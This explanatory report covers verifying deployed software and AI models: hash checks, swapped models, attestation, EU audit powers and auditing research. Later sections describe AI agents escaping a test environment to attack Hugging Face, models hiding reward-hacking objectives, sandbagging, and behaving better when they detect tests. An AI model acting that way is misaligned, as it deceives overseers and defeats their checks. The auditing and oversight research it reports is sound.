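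The weakness is that the machine computes the hash itself. A rigged machine could store the approved hash and display it on request. Nevada's rules therefore also call for HMAC, a calculation that mixes a key into the hash. If the inspector chooses a new key each time, the machine can't have stored the answer. But it could keep a clean copy of the approved program, calculate the answer from that, and run something else. The rules also require machines to search their rewritable memory for unintended programs, but a rigged machine could falsify the result because it runs the search itself.

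HMAC also makes up for a weakness in SHA-1, the older hash that Nevada specifies for these inspections. Since 2017, researchers have been able to produce two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, if they create both. A dishonest manufacturer could make such a pair, submit one file and install the other. With HMAC, the two files would almost certainly produce different results once the inspector added a new key.

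A safer method is to take out the machine's storage and read it on separate equipment. *Examination Report on the Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System* (Appel, 2025) describes a voting machine that lets officials either run a hash tool on the machine itself or move its memory card to another computer. Hart encrypts the voting application with the same key on every machine, because separate keys would give every machine a different hash.

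The start-up program is stored on the machine's main circuit board, not on the memory card. The processor checks that Hart signed this program, but it accepts any version Hart has signed, including one that no laboratory has reviewed. A second check detects whether the version has changed since the machine last started. Appel considers the design about as secure as is practical for such a system, but he still wants officials to check results against paper ballots because nobody can be completely sure what software a voting machine contains.

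Separate equipment helps only if no one has tampered with it. In Nevada, Ronald Harris used the inspectors' laptops to install his cheat. The state's definition of a control program now includes software that verifies other software, so a manufacturer needs approval to change a machine's built-in checker, just as it does to change the game. The rule does not cover the inspector's checker.

### A check that passed without comparing anything

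Texas examiners found several of these problems in voting equipment from the manufacturer ES&S. Mechler (2020), in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*, was following the company's instructions for checking a ballot scanner when he forgot to copy the file of trusted hashes. The company's script told him that the scanner's firmware matched the trusted file anyway. In simplified form, it worked like this:

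```
differences = text printed by compare(scanner_hashes, trusted_hashes)
if differences is empty: print "firmware matches"
```

When there was no trusted file, the comparison program sent its error message to a separate channel that the script ignored. The list of differences was empty, so the script reported a match. Checking the comparison program's return code, which is 0 for identical files, 1 for different files and 2 for an error, would have avoided the mistake. The scripts for ES&S's other scanners and voting devices had the same bug.

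Federal certification had not caught it. *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, explains that testers usually check whether a system works when people use it as intended. A tester who follows the manual always supplies the trusted file.

Mechler found two more weaknesses in the procedure. ES&S staff had sometimes checked the hashes for their customers, which he called a conflict of interest at best. Under the instructions for the computers that run elections, counties were to create "golden" hashes just after installation and compare later hashes with them. This can show that nothing has changed since installation, but if someone had installed the wrong software, its hashes would have become the standard. Mechler still recommended certification because two people working carefully could avoid the script's mistake, but he said he would not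 recommend future versions without substantial improvements.

A hash check also covers only the files on its list. The news site WhoWhatWhy describes a hash mismatch on ES&S's ExpressVote that came from an uncertified installation method. The Election Assistance Commission investigated, and the company's guidance to customers left one known file uninspected. The file may have been harmless, but anyone who knew about the exception would have known where to hide a change.

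Texas now keeps the trusted hashes away from the manufacturer, as the examiner Hurley (2024) recommended. According to the Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026), a training course for county officials, the laboratory creates the hashes, the federal commission passes them to the state, and the state emails them, encrypted, to counties. Counties must check the equipment themselves on delivery. Before each election they check a sample of each type of device, ten devices or 5%, whichever is fewer.

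A county with 60 ballot-marking devices therefore checks three. Checking even one would reveal that the manufacturer had put the wrong version on all 60, but if an intruder had altered six, a random sample of three would have only about a 28% chance of including any of them. The manufacturers still write the instructions and many of the commands that counties use for the comparison, so officials partly depend on the companies they are checking.

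### Knight Capital's eighth server

The wrong version of a program can end up in use by accident. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the trading firm Knight Capital describes a botched update that did its damage in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The program that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges ran on eight servers, and a technician copied the new code to only seven. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

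The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders arrived that morning with the setting on, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Because of a change made in 2005, Power Peg no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough, so it kept sending orders to the market. From 212 customer orders, the system made about four million trades.

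While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which brought the old function back there too. Comparing a hash of the program on each of the eight servers before the market opened would have taken seconds and shown that one server's copy was different. A source-code review would not have helped, because the new code was correct on the servers that had it.

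### Which changes need a new approval

Requiring every machine to match a certified hash makes repairs slow, so regulators have to decide which changes need another review. Nevada sorts changes mainly by the part of the machine they affect, and swapping one approved component for another doesn't count as a modification. The FDA usually goes by the effect of the change, and requires a new submission if it could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer makes that judgement itself and keeps the reasons in its own files. Neither approach guarantees that an approved change is an improvement. In aviation, airlines had to return many Airbus A320s to an earlier software version in 2025.

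AI devices put more strain on these rules because manufacturers want to retrain them regularly, and retraining changes the weights each time. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes in advance. The agency's guidance, finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for making and testing them, covering data, retraining, performance criteria and the release of updates
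- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new hospitals, and to release the new version only if, on a fixed set of test images, it detects at least 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears at least 85% of healthy patients. A version that passes can go to hospitals without a new submission. The plan doesn't cover changing the software to detect broken ribs as well.

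The FDA is then approving a procedure, so no single hash identifies the approved product. An inspector needs a list of every version released under the plan, with its hash and test results. The inspector also needs to know about the versions that failed, because repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. If a slightly inferior model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a company that trains and tests ten such models has a 65% chance of at least one pass.

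### The same weights in a different service

A company can hash a file of AI weights like any other file. But most people use proprietary models over the internet, where they can't see the file, and the weights are only one part of the service. The operator adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Filters may also block or replace an answer after the model has produced it.

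Routing can also make the system in use differ from the one that was audited. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to decide whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model would answer each request. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a fault had sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer documents. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of requests to that model, and some users noticed poorer answers.

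Operators also compress models to save money, a step called quantization. They might round a weight of 0.3172 to 0.3 so that it takes up less memory. The compressed file has a different hash, but the operator can sell the model under the same name.

Even a public test may use a different model from the one released. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. The difference became public only because Meta had released the weights, which let outsiders test them.

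### What hardware attestation proves

Some processors can provide evidence of what they are running, which is called attestation. The process is roughly this:

1. As the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. The auditor sends a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the hash and the number with a secret key that belongs to that chip.
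4. The auditor uses the chipmaker's certificate to check the signature, then compares the hash with the approved one.

If everything matches, a genuine chip loaded the approved software. This covers the weights and the system prompt only if the hashed software also checks them as it loads them. The auditor also needs evidence that users' requests go to that server, such as an encryption key that the signed report ties to it. Apple combined these ideas in its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024. Apple publishes hashes of the server software, and its phones send requests only to servers that can attest to running a published version.

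Attestation moves trust from the operator to the chipmaker, but the operator still has physical control of the chip. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and used them to forge Intel attestations. On AMD machines, they recovered signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation keys. The attack requires physical access to the server, so remote hackers pose only a modest risk, but an AI company suspected of swapping its own model already has that access.

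### Detecting a substituted model from its answers

An auditor without access to the server can still compare its answers with those of the approved model. Looking for identical text doesn't work, because the same model can answer the same question differently. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab asked one model the same question 1,000 times, with its random choices switched off, and got 80 different answers. The number of requests the server processed together varied, which slightly changed its arithmetic. After he corrected for this, all 1,000 answers were the same.

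Tests therefore compare distributions of answers. Suppose the approved model completes a sentence with "blue" 70% of the time, and the service does so 40% of the time. Many answers to several prompts can show that the difference is unlikely to be chance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2025). With an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected various alterations at a median rate of 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. The test can't show whether a provider had compressed the model, set it up badly or substituted another.

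A more sensitive method uses log probabilities, which show how likely a model rated each possible next word. Chauvin and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested one word of output at a time and averaged these numbers over repeated requests. They could detect a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But many services don't reveal log probabilities, and the method can't determine whether a change matters.

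*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers that claim to offer access to leading models. It found 17 of them used in 187 academic papers, and the services it tested failed about 46% of model identity checks. These resellers had an obvious motive to substitute cheaper models, so the figure is weak evidence about the developers' own services.

A provider can also deliberately make detection harder. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based on text alone performed poorly against compressed models and against providers that substituted a cheaper model for only some requests. If a provider did this for one request in twenty, an auditor who sent 100 requests would see about five answers from the cheaper model. A provider that recognised the auditor's questions could send all of them to the approved model, much as Volkswagen's cars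 ran cleanly in the laboratory. Auditors can reduce this risk by sending prompts that look like ordinary traffic from ordinary accounts.

All of these comparisons need a trustworthy reference. Anyone can run Meta's released weights, but only the developer can run the approved version of a proprietary model. An auditor would have to record a large set of the model's answers during the original evaluation, along with the exact system prompt and settings. The auditor would also have to keep the questions secret from the developer, which is difficult if the developer's own servers process them.

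## What regulators and auditors can demand of AI developers

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to order an AI developer to switch off logging that would record what examiners do with a model, as far as the evaluation requires. This lets the Commission keep its test questions secret from the developer. The power is part of what appears to be the widest right of inspection that any authority holds over AI models. In the United States and Britain, outsiders still see mostly what developers agree to show them.

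### The European Commission's access list

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate such a model if the information it has already collected is not enough to show whether the company complies with the Act. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. Unlike the EPA, which certifies cars, the Office does not certify models before release.

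Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces through which other programs send requests to a model, and through further technical means "including source code". The source code of a neural network reveals little, so a lot depended on what else the Commission could ask for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells it out. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission may demand:

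- use of the model through an API
- the source code
- the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is responding
- internal access, including every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

A decision demanding access must specify the components, the technical means and the deadline. The company must not attach restrictions that materially impede the evaluation. If the Commission only wanted to test whether users could bypass a chatbot's filters, API access would probably be enough. It would have a better reason to ask for the weights if it suspected that the model was hiding an ability.

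A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A request for access also restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

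### Who may look, and who may read the file

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had contracts with any AI company in at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess the expert's security arrangements before appointing them. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection proves justified.

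If the European Commission is preparing to fine a company, the company may see the evidence, which can include other firms' secrets. The Commission therefore normally shows the unredacted file only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass the contents to their client. If one of them joins the company or a competitor within three years after the investigation ends, both that person and the company must report it. American courts protect source code in software lawsuits in much the same way.

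### Letters before inspections

As of early December 2026, no decision demanding access to a model appears to have become public. The AI Office has begun with written questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can move on to an evaluation under Article 92.

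Some of the questions followed an incident in July, when AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission considered the information the companies had volunteered inadequate and asked both for more.

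The Act may not cover such incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and specialists quoted in the German press doubted that it applied. A Commission official replied that it could apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. If the specialists are right, the Commission's power starts only when a model is released, and by then the developer's staff may have used a dangerous model internally for months.

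A European Commission spokesman has warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. If it could run a copy of the weights there, the developer would have no logging to switch off. The Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which examiners would work inside the developer's organisation.

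### Source code as a last resort

The Act has different rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. National authorities supervise most of these systems and are entitled to the documentation and training data. Under Article 74(13), they can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and after tests and checks based on the other material have been exhausted or proved insufficient. A separate provision gives the private bodies that certify some of these systems access to the trained model and its parameters, again only after other means have failed.

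An authority that suspects a hidden rule in a hiring program must therefore test the program before it can read the code. Testing first makes sense for honest mistakes but is less useful against a program like Volkswagen's. Authorities will have few chances to use this power soon, because the main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

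### Trade agreements that protect source code

Governments have also promised one another not to demand source code. Technology companies wanted these promises because they feared that foreign governments would demand their code as a condition of market access.

| Agreement | Promise | Room for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP (Pacific Rim countries and the UK) | No demand for source code as a condition of importing, selling or using mass-market software | Software for critical infrastructure is outside the promise |
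| USMCA (United States, Mexico, Canada) | The same, and also covers algorithms expressed in the code | Regulators and courts may demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding, with safeguards against disclosure |
| EU–UK trade agreement | No demand for source code owned by the other side's people or companies | Exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting the public's safety online |

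The American exception would easily cover a regulator investigating one company's model after an accident. A rule that made every developer deposit its code before selling anything, as Nevada makes slot machine manufacturers submit theirs for review, would be harder to defend as a "specific" inspection. None of the clauses mentions model weights. A company could argue that weights are an algorithm in another form, but they are not source code in the ordinary sense, and no ruling seems to have settled the point.

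In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a clause limiting when governments can demand source code, which was under discussion in the World Trade Organization's talks on electronic commerce. It did so partly to keep room to regulate technology companies at home. The text that negotiators published in 2024 had no such clause.

### American laws and voluntary access

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It makes large developers publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on what developers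 report about themselves.

Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has compared the results for men and women and for different ethnic groups within the past year. The auditor needs the tool's past results but not its code. In 2024, researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers often couldn't tell whether an employer without a published audit was breaking the law or legitimately exempt.

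Government institutes get deeper access by request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its American counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with leading developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release, but add that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve non-public information.

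The Hugging Face incident shows what an auditor can learn when a developer consents to an investigation. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning at OpenAI and published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked, whereas early accounts said they were stealing the answers to their test. An outsider could hardly have reached that conclusion from Hugging Face's records alone. But METR cannot compel companies to cooperate, and another company could have refused.

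In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators can watch decisions being made instead of reading about them later. They may face pressures like those on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, although an outside organisation would pay the evaluators. Much will depend on whether they can publish findings that the companies dislike.

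### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how much the auditor saw and what the auditor took on trust. Brundage and his co-authors, many of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, propose four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Typical access | Could catch | Would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | API access to several versions of a model and a few internal documents, usually for weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
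| 2 | Some of the model's internals, logs and staff interviews, for months | Negligence and selective reporting of good results | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Weights, training data and continuous monitoring, for years | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

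The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters most for making safety evaluations proof against deception, which the description of Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, calls the "Volkswagen problem". At level 1 the auditor largely accepts the company's statements, as the EPA accepted Volkswagen's. At level 2 the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and uses statistical comparisons to check that the audited model is the one in public use, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Volkswagen would have had a fair chance of passing both levels, since its test results were reproducible and the approved cars were the ones it sold.

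Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Their recommendations leave the Volkswagen problem unsolved for now. That is defensible if most failures come from haste and carelessness, which level 2 can catch, but buyers and regulators should not treat a level 2 report as evidence that a developer is honest.

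The levels apply to companies as well as models, because auditors can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the risk from the company as a whole. A developer may offer its best-behaved model to the public while its own staff use a more capable one with fewer safeguards. It may also add a tool or relax a filter a week after the auditors leave. The EU's access list is as deep as level 3, but the Commission would use it to evaluate a particular model for a stated purpose, so it could learn a great deal about that model without learning what else the company was running.

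### Which kind of access is most dangerous

Developers' main objection to these demands is that weights and trade secrets might leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) break this objection down in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI. They consulted 39 experts and rated each kind of access against eight kinds of risk. Some of their ratings are below. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, and a dash means they considered the combination not applicable.

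| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending questions and reading answers | Medium | – | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals, including weights | High | – | High | – |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

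Even asking a model questions carries some risk, because a competitor can train an imitation on a large number of its answers. The study rates changing a model's internals as the most dangerous category overall. It describes its ratings as indicative, and they are the judgement of a group that included AI companies. Google supported the project. The study did not cover access by regulators.

Models can leak through outsiders. In February 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete set soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues instead recommend giving evaluators access through machines that block copying, with credentials that expire automatically and security checks on the evaluators themselves. The software group OpenMined has tested a system with Anthropic and AISI that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's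 tests, but so far only on small models that are not in commercial use.

The same paper recommends logging evaluators' sessions to guard against theft, whereas the Commission can have the developer turn off its logging. Both approaches are reasonable, because a log that would reveal a thief would also reveal the test questions. A neutral party could keep the log encrypted and open it only if there were signs of a leak. The regulation's access rules do not require this, but they do not seem to prevent it.

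### Finding a planted objective

Giving examiners access to a model's weights is worth the risk only if they can learn something from them. The best evidence on whether they can comes from auditing games, in which one team hides something in a model and others try to find it. Gambling regulators could have tested their laboratories in a similar way by submitting a rigged slot machine, but none of the published records describes such a test.

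Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. In training, an automatic grader called a reward model often scores an AI model's answers, and the model learns to give answers that score well. The researchers prepared their model in stages:

1. They wrote fictional documents about 52 quirks of such graders, for example that they favour recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model on the documents.
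2. They rewarded the model for exploiting most of the quirks, but left a few out.
3. They trained it not to admit what it was doing.

The model also exploited the quirks it had never practised exploiting, which suggested it had learned a general aim of pleasing the grader and not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, a method that separates a network's activity into thousands of patterns, many of which a person can label. For example, one pattern might become active whenever the text concerns graders' preferences.

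This result is encouraging for white-box inspection but doesn't show that access to weights alone is enough. The training data contained documents that described the quirks in plain English, so the teams had something like the engineers' memos in the Volkswagen case. An objective that a model acquired by accident would not come with a written description. Four teams are also too few to measure how much each kind of access contributed.

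### Models that underperform on purpose

AISI gave its auditors the harder task of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Sandbagging might let a model with dangerous abilities pass as harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team had to identify the underperforming ones.

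It could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Probes, simple detectors trained on a network's internal activity, did better on average, but the first team had given some models behaviours that misled the probes.

One method did consistently recover the hidden abilities. The auditors briefly trained each model on the task, and a single correct worked example was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. But the training sometimes improved the honest models too. If two models score 40% on a chemistry test and both score 60% after the extra training, one may have been hiding its knowledge while the other learned what the examiners wanted, and auditors can't tell which is which from the scores.

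That is good enough for many regulatory purposes. An authority deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what the model can do, and can act on the 60% without proving that anything was hidden. It would need other evidence to punish concealment.

The only method that worked requires examiners to change the model's weights, the kind of access rated most dangerous in the RUSI paper. Much of that danger disappears if the examiners train a copy on the developer's premises and delete it afterwards. A developer that offered only an API without training facilities would rule out this method.

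### Models that recognise a test

In both experiments people had put the behaviour into the models, but evaluation awareness can also arise without anyone planning it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if it were given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and human judges scored 0.92.

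There is evidence that some models behave better when they recognise a test, though recognition alone does not prove this. Schoen and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, found that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned being tested, and experiments suggested that this awareness was part of the cause. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

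By early 2026, models' apparent awareness of being tested was interfering with outside assessments. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no serious new misbehaviour in preliminary tests, which an examiner who only counted bad answers would have recorded as a pass. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the results would be strong evidence either way without substantial further work.

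The weights offer a partial remedy, which Hua and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model to add a certain kind of programmer's note to its code only when it believed it was being tested. This is a harmless version of a defeat device. They then computed a direction in the network's internal activity:

v = average activity on test-like prompts − average activity on prompts from ordinary use

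The examiners shifted the model's internal activity away from v while it worked. The model then behaved as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt indicated a test. They had to see and alter the activity inside the network, which an ordinary API does not allow, but they did not have to find a line of code that recognised the test.

The method could still fail. A model may recognise tests by several cues, and v may capture only some of them. The shift may also disturb unrelated behaviour, so any misconduct that appears could be a side effect. The researchers could confirm their result because they had trained the model and knew how it was supposed to behave outside the test. An auditor of a commercial model could not do this, though comparing the test results with records of real use would help.

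### Too few auditors

The tools are immature, and few people can use them. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote independent audits, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Money for the audits themselves should be easier to find. The institute estimates that auditing ten companies once a year at level 2 would cost around $10 million or more in total, a small sum for the leading developers.

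Brundage expects accounting and testing firms to enter the market, or new companies to form. Accounting firms know how to examine records and interview staff, which makes up much of a level 2 audit, but they would have to hire or subcontract people who can work with a model's internals. AI companies compete for the same people.

The shortage also makes independence harder to achieve. Many experienced evaluators gained their experience under contract with AI developers, and the Commission must take recent contracts into account when it appoints an expert. A strict reading of this rule would exclude some of the most capable candidates. However, the EU's regulation does not ban experts with recent contracts, so the Commission could still appoint one if it judged the connection harmless. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, and a rule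 that someone other than the audited company must pay for audits from level 3 upwards.
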